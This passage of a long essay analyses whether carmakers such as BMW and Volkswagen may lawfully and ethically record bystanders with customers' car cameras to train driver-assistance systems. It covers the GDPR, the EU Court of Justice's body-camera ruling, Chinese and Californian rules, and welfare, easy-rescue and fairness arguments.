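Courts divide the legitimate interest test in Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR into three parts. The company must have a legitimate aim, the processing must be necessary for that aim, and the interests of the people recorded must not outweigh it.

Better emergency braking is clearly a legitimate aim. BMW's hope of selling more cars doesn't change that, because the EU Court of Justice accepted in 2024 (C-621/22) that a commercial interest can be legitimate as long as it is lawful. But this aim justifies only the uses of recordings that serve it. Under its notice, Volkswagen can use recordings to develop "services" as well as driving functions, use them in legal disputes, and disclose them to courts and prosecutors. Volkswagen would have to justify each of these uses separately, and the argument that better braking saves children's lives does little to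 justify developing unspecified services.

Processing is necessary if the company could not reasonably achieve its aim in a less intrusive way. For the school clip, the answer depends on which part of the recording is at issue:

- **The seconds around the braking.** These are the part that engineers need most, and staged scenes can replace only some such clips.
- **The rest of the two minutes.** For accident research, the French data protection authority recommends keeping 45 seconds before an event and 15 seconds after it, according to Sella-Villa. BMW's maximum is twice as long, so the company should be able to explain what the extra minute adds.
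- **The child's uncovered face.** Masking faces made little difference to finding pedestrians in most experiments, and BMW itself began with masked clips. It would need evidence that a particular function works worse without faces.
- **The exact position.** Avoiding duplicates and finding problem junctions are good reasons to collect it, but weaker reasons to keep it once engineers have finished those checks.

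The third part is to weigh BMW's aim against the interests of the child and the other people in the clip. Under Article 6(1)(f), a person's interests may prevail "in particular where the data subject is a child". It also matters whether people could reasonably expect the processing, according to Recital 47 in the GDPR's introduction. Few parents at a school gate would expect a passing car to send a video of their child to BMW in Munich, though they may expect it to have cameras.

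A 2023 judgment against Meta, the owner of Facebook, shows how this could count against a carmaker. In C-252/21, the Court doubted that product improvement could outweigh users' interests, given the scale of Meta's processing, its effect on users and the fact that they could not reasonably expect it. The comparison is limited because Meta was combining data about known users from many websites and apps, whereas BMW does not try to identify anyone and wants to prevent injuries.

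A short clip with the child's face covered and a fixed deletion date would probably pass the test, because the risk to the child is small and the people better braking protects include children who walk to school. A two-minute clip with an uncovered face, an exact position and no deletion date would be much harder to justify, because BMW could achieve most of its aim with less data.

The carmaker first applies this test to whole categories of recordings, before any car has filmed anyone. A regulator or court may review the result later, but nobody represents the child when the carmaker decides.

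#### Clips that reveal religion or health

Legitimate interest is not enough for the data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR, which include data revealing a person's religion, health or political opinions. A company needs explicit consent or another of the article's narrow exceptions. The clip of the man going into a mosque to pray may seem to fall under this rule.

The EU's data protection authorities say in their 2019 guidelines on video devices that video comes under Article 9 if a company uses it to deduce such sensitive facts, but not merely because someone could. BMW's software sorts the man into the category "person", so under the guidelines the company could still rely on legitimate interest. In 2022, however, the Court of Justice applied Article 9 to published information that indirectly revealed someone's sexual orientation (C-184/20), which leaves some doubt about the mosque clip.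 Volkswagen's notice lists several Article 9 exceptions in its general part, but for recordings from cars it names only legitimate interest.

### A missing sign near Salzburg

The GDPR also requires companies to tell people about the recording. In 2019 Austrian police stopped a Volkswagen test car near Salzburg because they had noticed unusual attachments, which turned out to be cameras. The car was testing and training a system to prevent accidents, and it recorded the traffic around it so that engineers could analyse errors. In July 2022 the data protection authority of Lower Saxony, Volkswagen's home state, fined the company €1.1 million. LfD Niedersachsen's *1,1 Millionen Euro Bußgeld gegen Volkswagen* (2022) gives four grounds:

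| GDPR article | What Volkswagen had failed to do |
|---|---|
| 13 | Put magnetic signs on the car with a camera symbol and information for other road users |
| 28 | Sign a data processing contract with the company that carried out the drives |
| 35 | Assess the risks to people's data, and how to limit them, before the drives began |
| 30 | Describe its technical and organisational safeguards in its records of processing |

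The authority rated all four breaches as minor, and Volkswagen had already corrected them. The company cooperated and accepted the fine. Barbara Thiel, then head of the authority, said the authority had no objection to the drives themselves or to collecting and using personal data during them. She gave weight to the aim of preventing accidents.

Carmakers can therefore cite the case as support for recording bystanders without consent, as long as they inform people and do the required paperwork. But the test car was part of a company fleet, and the authority stressed that the breaches were unrelated to production cars. Police also discovered the recording only because the equipment looked odd, and a customer's car would have no odd-looking equipment to alert them.

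### What the German authorities said about customers' cars

Two years later, Volkswagen approached data protection authorities before it began collecting images from customers' cars. The authority in Lower Saxony discussed the plan with those in Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg, where the group's brands Audi and Porsche are based. BayLDA, Bavaria's data protection authority for companies, published their position in *Datenschutzbehörden im Austausch mit der Volkswagen AG über neuartige Datenverarbeitung in Kundenfahrzeugen*.

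The authorities called the fully informed consent of the vehicle's users a central condition. They agreed that targeted collection could improve assistance systems and so make roads safer. They also pointed out that the data would no longer come only from specially marked development vehicles, and said the plan raised further legal questions. Volkswagen still had to agree with them on the exact events that would trigger collection.

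The statement was neither an approval nor a ban. It left open whether legitimate interest covers bystanders and how they should be informed when the car is unmarked. The Lower Saxony and Bavarian authorities' annual reports for 2025 list no chapter on the programme in their contents, so any answers there would be hard to find.

The authorities also have little time to spare. Lower Saxony's authority received 4,022 complaints in 2025, 70% more than the year before, according to LfD Niedersachsen's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*. More than 750 concerned private video surveillance, such as a neighbour's camera pointing at the street. Its fines that year totalled about €705,000, less than the single fine against Volkswagen in 2022.

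### The judgment on body cameras

The law on notice became stricter on 18 December 2025, when the EU Court of Justice decided case C-422/24. Stockholm's public transport company, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik, had given its ticket inspectors body cameras. *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport* (Pingen, 2026) explains that the cameras recorded images and sound throughout a shift and overwrote the footage after a short time unless an inspector saved it. BMW's cars store footage temporarily in the same way, but their software selects what to save.

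Sweden's privacy authority fined the company 16 million kronor in 2021 for several breaches, including giving passengers too little information, according to PPC Land's *Body cameras require immediate disclosure under GDPR, EU court rules*. The company replied that a more lenient rule applied because it had collected the data indirectly.

Article 13 of the GDPR requires a company that collects data from a person to inform them at that moment. If the data comes from another source, Article 14 usually gives the company up to a month to inform the person. Article 14 also has an exception, which would be very useful to a carmaker, that lets the company publish general information instead if informing each person would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

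The Court ruled that Article 13 applies to the body cameras. According to its press release, *GDPR* (2025), a company collects data directly when it observes someone, even if that person does nothing and does not know about it. Lewis Silkin's *A CJEU holiday gift* (2025) quotes the Court's concern that applying Article 14 instead could encourage hidden surveillance. In *Cameras just became a transparency problem*, the law firm E+H considers the loss of Article 14's exceptions the most important practical result.

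#### How far it reaches moving cars

The ruling is narrow. Its official summary, *Case C-422/24, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (2026), refers only to body cameras worn by ticket inspectors on public transport. The Court did not consider recording by moving cars.

A carmaker such as BMW could argue that its case is different because it gets its clips from a customer's car, whereas ticket inspectors work for the transport company and stand in front of the passenger. The Court said that Article 14 applies where a company has no direct contact with the person and gets the data from another source, and BMW could say that the customer is that source.

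The argument is weak because BMW chooses the trigger events, writes the software that saves the clip and decides what to use it for. The customer agrees once and may never see the video. Lower Saxony's authority had also applied Article 13 to a moving car in 2022, when it fined Volkswagen for the missing signs. A court would probably extend the reasoning to customers' cars, but none of these decisions settles the point.

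If Article 13 applies, the Court allows carmakers to put the most important information on a warning sign and the rest somewhere easily accessible, such as a website. For private dashcams, German authorities have suggested showing the name of the person or company responsible, a camera symbol and a short web address on several sides of the car. According to DataGuidance, cars with dashcams in Germany do not usually display this information.

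Even a good sign would do little in traffic. If a pedestrian can read it from up to 10 metres away, both as the car approaches and as it drives off, they have less than a second and a half to do so at 50 kilometres an hour. The sign would also show only that the car can record, because the car saves a clip after something has happened. Once most new cars carry the same symbol, people will stop noticing it.

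A sign would still help someone who has a reason to look. A father whose child ran in front of a car could read the web address on the sign while the car was stopped and know whom to ask about a clip. Without a sign, he would have to recognise the model, know about the programme and guess that the driver had joined it.

### Asking for a clip, or for its deletion

A company has to find a person's data before it can meet a request for access (Article 15 of the GDPR) or deletion (Article 17), or act on an objection (Article 21). Volkswagen says it can't link a recording to anyone unless that person supplies more information. BMW warns that even with more information, it may be unable to meet a request if it can't identify the person with certainty.

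Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company generally does not have to collect extra information about people just to answer their requests. The rule makes sense because otherwise BMW would need to run face recognition on its archive to find everyone who might make a request. But if a person supplies enough information to be identified, the company has to act on the request.

The father outside the school knows the street, the date and the time to within a few minutes, and BMW keeps the exact time and position of each clip, so a search should find one recording or none. BMW would then have to check that the child in the clip is his. This is harder if the software has covered the child's face, though clothes and the sequence of events might be enough. Before sending a copy, BMW would also have to make sure that the copy did not reveal too much about the other children in it.

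A woman who walks to the station every morning has almost no chance of making a successful request about any recordings of her. She doesn't know which cars braked near her or when, and a company can't reasonably search for her along the whole route. For her request to have a chance, she would have to send the company a record of her movements, which would tell it more about her than it knew before.

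A bystander's complaint to a regulator may also fail. An Austrian court decided in September 2025 that people have no standing to complain under the GDPR if nobody has processed their data, according to a case list in *Privacy in Bavaria* (2026), a newsletter from the Bavarian data protection authority for public bodies. If other courts follow that decision, bystanders might first have to show that a clip of them exists. A regulator can still investigate without a complaint if it has the staff and a reason to do so.

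### Sella-Villa's third-party privacy problem

Sella-Villa argues that these difficulties arise because privacy law is built around the relationship between a company and its customer. A driver can read the terms, change a setting or buy another car, and a passenger can at least ask the driver. A bystander, whom Sella-Villa calls a third party, has no relationship with the company and so no way to bargain with it.

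The third-party privacy problem arises when a company has the technology to collect and keep data about outsiders, and the law encourages or even requires it to use those data further. Sella-Villa avoids the term "bystander privacy" because it suggests that the company records people by accident, whereas a car must observe everyone nearby to protect its driver.

#### Immediate safety and later systems

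Sella-Villa distinguishes data for "proximate safety" from data for "iterative safety." Proximate safety means avoiding a particular collision and determining who was to blame if one happens. When the car detects the child and brakes, it uses the images for this purpose and could discard them seconds later. Iterative safety means improving later systems, and companies collect data from many cars over a long time to do this. BMW's clip of the child serves this second purpose.

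Data for immediate safety is needed only for a limited time. EU law requires new cars to have an event data recorder, which stores information from shortly before, during and immediately after a crash. Sella-Villa doubts that legitimate interest could justify keeping bystanders' data for longer than that if the only aim is to determine fault.

The aim of improving later systems sets no such limit, because data from another near miss might always be useful. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also gives carmakers a reason to record a lot of data and keep it, because a court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. The Data Act requires makers of connected products to give users access to the data the products generate, and users may pass some of it on.

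Companies are supposed to share much of this material in anonymous form, but Sella-Villa expects recipients to be able to identify people by combining it with other data. Identifying one person can also make it possible to identify others. In a Danish case in which a car hit a police officer, prosecutors used video from a Tesla as evidence. Once the video was linked to the officer, it could be linked to everyone else involved.

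#### Why the two EU laws fall short

Sella-Villa describes a "privacy rights cliff" under the GDPR. Bystanders cannot object if a company can justify the processing as a legal obligation, as part of its contract with the driver, or as protection of someone's life. Sella-Villa also thinks they cannot have the data deleted where the company needs it to meet vehicle-approval rules or defend itself in court. That leaves them with only the right to be told that a car recorded them and the right to access their data.

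The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, classifies vehicle safety systems as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems normally have to assess foreseeable risks to the fundamental rights of everyone affected, but Article 2(2) exempts vehicle systems from most of these duties. The EU only has to take the duties into account when it writes future rules on vehicle approval. Even a full risk assessment would describe the danger to bystanders without giving them a new right. Sella-Villa has some hope for the future approval rules, which could require design changes or limits on storage and sharing.

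#### The best reply

No law requires BMW or Volkswagen to collect the training clips they take from customers' cars, and both companies rely on legitimate interest. Article 21 of the GDPR therefore gives bystanders a right to object, which both companies' privacy notices acknowledge. If someone objects, the company must stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. If the objection succeeds, the person can also demand deletion.

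The GDPR also contains duties that protect people who never make a request. A company must collect no more data than it needs (Article 5), build privacy into its systems (Article 25) and assess serious risks in advance (Article 35). Regulators can enforce these duties without identifying the people recorded. A rule that cars must mask faces before upload would protect bystanders better than a right that few of them use.

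Sella-Villa's concern that companies could avoid the GDPR altogether also looks less serious now. It draws on two judgments in which the EU's General Court took a narrow view of when people are identifiable. The higher Court of Justice has since set both aside (C-479/22 P in 2024 and C-413/23 P in 2025), although it still accepts that the same data can be personal for one company and not for another.

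The reply is a strong account of the law, but Sella-Villa's criticism still applies to much of what happens in practice. A right to object is little use to the woman on her way to the station, who can't tell the company which clips show her. The general duties depend on regulators checking whether a carmaker really needs two minutes of video and an unobscured face. German regulators began discussing this with Volkswagen before the first clip arrived, but the public has seen little of the result.

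### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, unless people's interests outweigh the companies' interests or another law requires consent. Companies would have to limit the data they use and give people an unconditional right to object.

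This would change little for BMW and Volkswagen, which already rely on legitimate interest. Bystanders would no longer have to give reasons for an objection, and the company could not override it. Bystanders would still have to show which clip they appear in.

Two other proposed changes could matter more. One would state that information is not personal data for a company if the company has no means of identifying the person that it is reasonably likely to use. A carmaker might then argue that the GDPR does not apply to its clips because it cannot identify anyone in them. That would be hard to defend for a clip that shows an uncovered face and records the exact time and place, but easier for a masked clip that the company passes to a partner without the location.

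The other change concerns access requests. Bavaria's data protection authority for companies, BayLDA, says that more and more people use data protection complaints to gain an advantage in unrelated disputes, such as those over custody or dismissal. Its *15. Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026) welcomes the Commission's plan to limit complaints about access requests made for such purposes. The rule could also affect bystanders who have a good reason to ask that is unrelated to data protection, such as a cyclist who wants the clip of a crash in order to sue the driver for compensation.

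The changes to the GDPR were still proposals when the Bavarian authority published its report in March 2026. The authority in Lower Saxony said that Germany's data protection authorities had jointly criticised them. The authorities proposed placing more responsibility on manufacturers, especially those of IT products. The existing test applies until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

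### China's masking rule

China's *Several Provisions on Automobile Data Security Management*, a trial regulation that took effect in October 2021, has a specific rule for people outside the car. Article 8 applies when a car collects their personal information for driving safety and the company cannot obtain their consent. The company must anonymise this information before sending it out of the car, for example by deleting pictures in which people are identifiable or by obscuring their faces. Article 6 encourages companies to process data inside the car unless they really need to send it.

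A carmaker in China has to cover the child's face before the clip leaves the car, rather than weigh its interests against the child's as it would in Germany. BMW's original arrangement in Europe was close to this rule. Since September, however, its European cars have been able to upload unaltered faces, and doing so in China would appear to break the rule.

China's fixed rule is easier to check than the European test. An inspector can drive a car past a hundred people and count the uncovered faces in the data it sends. Under the European test, the inspector would first have to decide whether BMW needs the faces. But the Chinese rule is less flexible, because it makes no exception for a function that demonstrably needs data on where a pedestrian is looking.

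The regulation treats obscuring a face as a way to anonymise a picture, although the Street View cases had already shown that this may not be enough. Article 73 of China's Personal Information Protection Law sets a higher standard, under which information is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person from it or restore the original.

These rules have purposes besides privacy. Article 3 classifies video from outside the car that contains faces or number plates as "important data", a category that also includes traffic flows around military sites. Companies must store such data in China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. These requirements restrict foreign carmakers in particular, but they do not protect pedestrians from the Chinese authorities.

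### The United States and California

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and a company may usually film people on a public street without their consent or advance justification. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act, so a carmaker that promised to mask faces but didn't would risk an investigation, though one that made no promises to bystanders would be harder to pursue.

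Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry. The act does not count ordinary photographs as biometric identifiers, so a carmaker takes less legal risk by recording faces in Illinois than by running face recognition on the footage.

California's Consumer Privacy Act comes closest to the GDPR. Its definition of personal information includes anything that "could reasonably be linked" with a particular person or household (Civil Code, section 1798.140), which can cover video of a bystander. Businesses above a certain size must give notice when they collect such information. Californians can ask what a company holds about them, have it delete information it collected from them, and tell it not to sell or share their information.

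The main difference from Europe is that a carmaker in California may generally record the child without first having a legal ground, which BMW needs in Germany. The parents have to exercise their rights afterwards, and they would run into the same difficulty as in Germany, because section 1798.145 does not require a business to link information to a person if it does not normally keep the information linked that way.

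California's Senate Bill 296, in force since 2024, also restricts what companies may do with recordings from cameras inside the vehicle. It protects the driver and passengers but not the people the outside cameras film.

Children get some extra protection. Under section 1798.120, a business may not sell or share the personal information of a child under 16 without opt-in consent, which a parent must give if the child is under 13. This applies only if the business knows the child's age or wilfully disregards it. A carmaker whose software labels everyone only as a person could say it does not know their ages, but that would be hard to believe for a clip recorded outside a primary school at the start of the school day.

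## The moral case for collecting the data

Whether a company ought to make a recording is a separate question from whether the law permits it. Supporters of fleet data collection can appeal to the deaths it may prevent, a duty to help others when helping requires little sacrifice, and fairness among people who share the roads.

### Small intrusions and prevented deaths

The welfare argument has three premises:

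1. Recordings from customers' cars bring safer driving systems into use sooner, which prevents deaths and injuries.
2. The recordings intrude only slightly on nearly everyone they show.
3. Preventing many deaths and serious injuries justifies slight intrusions, even on a very large number of people.

Therefore, carmakers may collect the recordings.

Suppose that an emergency braking system will save 1,000 lives a year once most cars have it, and that customers' recordings bring it forward by six months. People replace their cars gradually, so the system saves few lives at first. Let L(t) be the number of lives it saves per year at time t, in years. Without the recordings, the same curve starts half a year later. The total gain is

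∫ [L(t) − L(t − 0.5)] dt = 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 lives,

however slowly people buy new cars, as long as the pace is the same in both cases.

The illustrative fleet of 100,000 cars would send 2.4 million clips in two years. If each clip shows 20 bystanders, that makes 48 million appearances, or 96,000 for each life saved. Most people would consider one death much worse than 96,000 brief appearances in clips that hardly anyone watches. Someone who refuses to add up small harms to different people has even less reason to object, because no single appearance is nearly as bad as a death.

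The exchange also looks good for a typical individual. In a country of 80 million people, saving 500 lives would lower the average person's risk of death by 1 in 160,000, which is about the risk of driving 570 miles at the American fatality rate that RAND used. In return, the average person would appear in 0.6 clips.

But a few of the intrusions may be serious. If one in a million appearances in the recordings helped a violent former partner find someone, 48 people would be in danger. Collecting the data could probably still be justified if the recordings save 500 lives, but not if they save only a few.

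#### If other data would do almost as well

The figure of 500 is based on the assumption that developers would need six more months without customers' recordings. The delay might be much shorter if they used test cars, paid drivers and simulation instead. The table shows how the figure changes with the length of the delay.

| Delay without customers' recordings | Lives saved by using them | Appearances per life saved |
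|---|---|---|
| Six months | 500 | 96,000 |
| One month | 83 | 576,000 |
| One week | 19 | 2.5 million |
| None | 0 | No lives saved |

If the delay were one week, more people would be in danger from a former partner than the recordings would save. But the alternatives also film people. If hired cars would have filmed bystanders 40 million times to produce the same system, using customers' cars adds only 8 million appearances, or about 420,000 for each of the 19 lives saved.

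Supporters can reply that nobody knows in advance how long the delay would be. Even a one-in-ten chance of a six-month delay means 50 more deaths on average. That is a good reason to take the argument seriously before the evidence is in, but also for carmakers to run the comparison that would show what customers' clips add.

The same calculation applies to each safeguard. In this example, each day of delay leads to almost three more deaths, so a company would have a serious argument against masking faces if masking really slowed it down. If masking causes no delay, the welfare argument supports it, because it reduces the intrusion without leading to more deaths.

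### RAND's estimate of the cost of delay

Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote RAND's study of test miles, later estimated what delay could cost. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared selling automated cars as soon as they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are much safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios for the United States:

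| | Early sale | Late sale |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when sales begin | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% better) | By 2035 | By 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The 20-year wait leads to 520,000 more deaths, an average of 26,000 a year. Buyers trust the nearly perfect cars more and adopt them faster, but not fast enough to make up for the late start. Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures. Selling the cars early saved more lives in the long term in all of them and in the short term in most.

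That agreement is limited evidence because the model does not predict how quickly people will buy the cars or how quickly the cars will improve. According to its documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, users enter their own assumptions and the model calculates the resulting deaths. The early-sale scenario assumes that Americans travel more each year, which would lead to more deaths without automated cars. It also assumes that the cars improve as they drive more miles and that no public backlash stops their sale. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and might cause the greatest loss of life of all. No such car had gone on sale by the end of 2020, so the totals are now illustrations rather than possible forecasts. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and stated that he had no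 influence on the research.

The study is about when companies should sell automated cars, not whose recordings should train them. In the two scenarios, the cars become nearly perfect only five years apart. If better data had let developers in the late-sale scenario reach that level by 2035, the twenty-year wait would have been five years shorter. The other fifteen years come from the decision not to sell the cars earlier.

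Kalra and Groves concluded that waiting would do little harm only if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, which they considered implausible. Waymo's safety record makes such improvement more plausible today, because the company achieved that record with its own fleet in a handful of cities. So their RAND study gives good reasons to think that delay is harmful, but much weaker ones to think that carmakers need recordings from private cars to avoid delay.

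### Easy rescue

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer described a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. The passer-by obviously ought to wade in and save the child, even though their clothes will get muddy. Singer drew the general principle that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. A more moderate version requires us to help only if we would sacrifice nothing morally significant.

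Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, extended the idea to medical records. They also proposed a collective version for cases in which many people must contribute. If everyone could post a few millilitres of blood and together end a shortage, they argue, everyone ought to do so. Applied to cars, the argument runs:

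1. If many people can together prevent grave harm at a small cost to each, each of them ought to contribute.
2. Recordings of ordinary streets, taken together, help to prevent deaths.
3. Appearing in a short, well-protected recording costs a bystander little.

Therefore, bystanders ought to accept being recorded.

For medical records, Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that the risk to individuals is low. They estimate that data breaches at American healthcare providers affected about 0.02% of the population a year, whereas traffic accidents injured about 0.7%. They conclude that ethics committees should normally let researchers use records without consent when the risk is minimal. They also worry that asking for consent distorts research, because people who agree differ from those who refuse in age, income and health. Refusals could distort car data too. If wheelchair users refused more often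 than others and companies removed them from the clips, the software might become worse at recognising wheelchair users.

The comparison with medical records has a weakness. A hospital keeps a patient's record whether or not researchers use it, so research adds little risk. But a car would normally overwrite its video of a bystander, so the company creates the risk by saving the clip. There is also no published breach rate for training clips to compare with the 0.02%.

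#### Ploug's and Müller's objections

*In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (Ploug, 2020) argues that research may prevent no harm and that people can help others more reliably, such as by giving blood or money. Ploug adds that research can hurt people even without a breach, for instance when a study of what obesity costs society adds to the stigma of being obese. Street recordings carry a similar risk if someone uses them to map food vendors or delivery workers. Ploug concludes that people have only an imperfect duty to take part, meaning that they should help others but may choose how.

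Ploug also objects that Porsdam Mann and colleagues define easy rescue too broadly, as a duty to provide any large benefit at a small cost. Under that definition, a passer-by might have to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child who is happily bathing in the pond. Emergency braking clearly counts as rescue because it prevents deaths, but a more comfortable parking function does not, so the duty would not cover every use in BMW's "related vehicle technologies".

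Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development*, adds that sharing a medical record does not itself rescue anyone. If a doctor uses software trained on that record to save a patient years later, the doctor is the rescuer. The delay alone seems unimportant, since blood donors also help patients they will never meet. The uncertainty matters more, because donated blood will probably reach a patient, whereas a clip from a car may not improve the driving software.

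#### One person among 48 million

In the invented example, each appearance saves on average 1/96,000 of a life. Leaving out one bystander would lose even less than that, probably nothing, because additional data helps less as the training set grows. A bystander could therefore say that the pond example does not apply, since the child will be equally safe without their help.

The collective version of the duty meets this objection, because if every blood donor reasoned that way, there would be no donated blood. But it also follows from the objection that a company loses little by respecting a refusal. If 1,000 people asked BMW to delete the clips that show them, the system would almost certainly work as well as before. The duty of easy rescue can therefore justify a large collection without justifying the company in overriding any one person's objection.

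#### When a company holds the recordings

Unlike Singer's passer-by, who decides to help and knows when the rescue is over, a bystander recorded in a clip makes no decision. The bystander is more like someone whose umbrella a stranger grabs to pull the child out of the pond. You would probably forgive the stranger for not asking, but you would expect the umbrella back. You might feel differently about a company that took umbrellas all over town in case a child fell in, kept them as long as its business required, and lent them to its partners.

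A company that profits from saving lives is still rescuing people, as a paid lifeguard is. The greater difficulty is that even if drivers have a duty to help by sharing their data, that duty does not give a company the right to enforce it, just as a charity may not take money from your wallet even if you have a duty to give.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues would leave such decisions to ethics committees and, in riskier cases, to a public authority that answers to elected politicians. Researchers would have to show that their work has significant value for public health and that existing data would not be enough. A public fund would compensate anyone harmed by a breach, without requiring proof of fault. Carmakers initially decide these questions themselves. They would have a much stronger claim on bystanders' help if an independent body approved each programme in advance and a fund compensated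 anyone the programme harmed.

### Fair contribution

The fairness argument starts from the fact that people put one another at risk on the roads:

1. People who impose or share road risk, and gain from safer roads, should do a fair share of the work of reducing that risk.
2. Nearly everyone who uses the roads shares the risk and gains when it falls.
3. Allowing cars to make short, protected recordings is a fair share.

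Therefore, road users should accept the recordings.

Müller explains that supporters of a duty to share health records often compare it with paying taxes. Citizens pay even though some of the money goes to things they dislike, and most regard this as fair because everyone does their part. Porsdam Mann and colleagues also mention jury service.

The argument is most convincing for drivers. They choose to move a tonne or two of metal through streets where children walk, and they already accept licences, insurance and speed limits in return. Sending a clip of an emergency stop is a modest addition to these obligations. The argument is weaker for cyclists and pedestrians, who endanger others far less and arguably did not choose the risk. They do gain from better braking, perhaps more than drivers do, because they have no car to protect them.

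A benefit alone is a weak reason to demand something in return. If your neighbour plants a beautiful front garden, you enjoy it every day but owe nothing towards the plants. Supporters of data collection could reply that safer roads are more like street lighting, which benefits everyone and is impractical to decline. Everyone pays for street lights through taxes, including people who don't want them.

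However, elected politicians set taxes, whereas a carmaker sets the terms of its own programme. Ploug also points out that a health record reveals something about a person, while money reveals nothing about the person who pays it. A video clip recorded outside a clinic may also reveal something about a person.

The recordings also distribute the loss of privacy unfairly, because pedestrians may lose more of it than drivers despite causing less danger. They may show a pedestrian's face, clothes and way of walking, but little more of a passing driver than a number plate and a shape behind glass. Someone who lives on a busy street and walks everywhere will also appear far more often than someone who drives from a private garage to an office car park.

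Carmakers could correct some of this. They could collect more data from participating drivers, such as how they brake and steer, while masking pedestrians as thoroughly as the training allows. They could also fund compensation through a small charge on each new car with the function, so that drivers would pay for harm to bystanders.

### What the public should get in return

A contribution is fair only if others contribute too. A company that keeps both the recordings the public supplies and the profits is asking for solidarity but offering little in return. Data solidarity is the idea that people should share both the benefits and the burdens of using data. For cars, this could mean compensating people harmed by a recording and making some of what companies learn available to everyone.

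Companies can argue, with some truth, that they already give the public safer cars in return for the data. A pedestrian benefits from a BMW that brakes in time without having to buy one. But suppose a carmaker builds a tenth of all cars and keeps its improvement to itself. A system that would save 1,000 lives a year if every car had it would then save about 100. Volvo instead let other carmakers use its patent on the modern seat belt for free, a decision that has reportedly saved millions of lives.

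#### Why companies keep their safety data

In 2023, for *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people who work with data on crashes and near misses, each at a different organisation developing automated driving. They asked why companies rarely share this data. All twelve saw benefits in sharing, and one complained that autonomous cars in the San Francisco Bay Area "just collect the same data over and over". Yet none reported using crash or near-miss data from outside their own company to design their systems.

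The interviewees feared that rivals could learn four things from a company's clips. The choice of clips shows which situations the company considers dangerous. The format and labels give clues about its software and sometimes about sensors it has not released. The failures show where its cars are weak, and crash recordings can show who might be legally responsible. Preparing the data is also expensive, with 600 to 700 people labelling it at one company.

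Most interviewees thought that companies could deal with privacy through technical measures such as blurring faces. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that companies may even use privacy as an excuse for not sharing. They found their interviewees through personal contacts, so these people may be more open than their colleagues. Nobody in the study spoke for bystanders. Another study that Sandhaus worked on located food vendors in blurred photographs of New York, which suggests that blurring would not make a widely shared archive harmless.

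#### Sharing and the risk of leaks

Sharing means that more companies hold each clip, but it could also reduce the number of clips they need. Suppose five carmakers each collect 1.2 million clips a year, and each clip has a 1% chance per year of leaking from each company that holds it. If all five hold a clip and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%.

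| Arrangement | Clips recorded per year | Clips expected to leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Each company keeps its own | 6 million | 60,000 |
| All five share everything | 6 million | 294,000 |
| They record a fifth as much and share it | 1.2 million | 59,000 |

In the last arrangement, every company still gets 1.2 million clips, bystanders appear in a fifth as many recordings, and slightly fewer clips leak. But that result depends on companies recording less. If they share their clips but keep collecting as many as before, nearly five times as many will leak. Clips from another carmaker's cameras may also be less useful, so the companies might not be able to cut their recording by four-fifths.

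Companies could share lessons without handing over the clips. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe an American network for monitoring medicines in which researchers send their questions to hospitals and other data holders, which return totals where possible and keep the records. Similarly, a regulator could have each company test a new braking system on its own archive and send back only the scores. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed someone who was working on federated learning between companies for a similar purpose.

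Companies could also describe a dangerous situation in numbers. For the child outside the school, these would include the gap between the vans, the child's speed and the time the driver had to brake. Other developers could then recreate the scene in a simulator without seeing the child or the street. The numbers would help a system decide when to brake but, like Mobileye's road descriptions, would not help a camera system recognise a half-hidden child. Rivals could also still learn from them which situations the company worries about.

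#### Deciding who gets what

Sandhaus and colleagues recommend that policymakers separate safety knowledge that companies should share from design knowledge that they may keep. Accident investigators might then receive the full clip of a serious crash, while other carmakers receive a description of the scene. The public could see how often each self-driving system brakes too late. The researchers also suggest universities as intermediaries. Several interviewees were more willing to share data with academics, because doing so would improve their company's reputation and expose less to competitors. The researchers say academics should refuse agreements without a commitment to publish adequate data, since a university that agreed to keep the data secret would give the public little.

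Companies could object that they would spend less on finding and labelling rare scenes if competitors got the results for free. Policymakers could address this by making the recipients pay part of the cost, or by subsidising the work in exchange for access.

Drivers may be harder to persuade. One interviewee noted that many rare events involve drivers doing something illegal, such as looking at a phone, and customers may refuse to join if an investigator could see the clip. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem through reporting systems that do not punish people for what they report. Carmakers could remove the driver's identity before sharing data from a near miss. But after a serious crash, the injured person has a strong claim to know what happened, even if some drivers then leave the programme.

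## The moral case against collecting the data

The most obvious objection to fleet data collection is that it records people who never consented. A driver who dislikes the terms of a data programme can leave it, but children and parents recorded outside a school never agreed to take part. Critics also argue that people are entitled to some privacy in public places, that records of movement give too much power to whoever holds them, and that individual choices can't protect privacy as a shared good.

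### Consent

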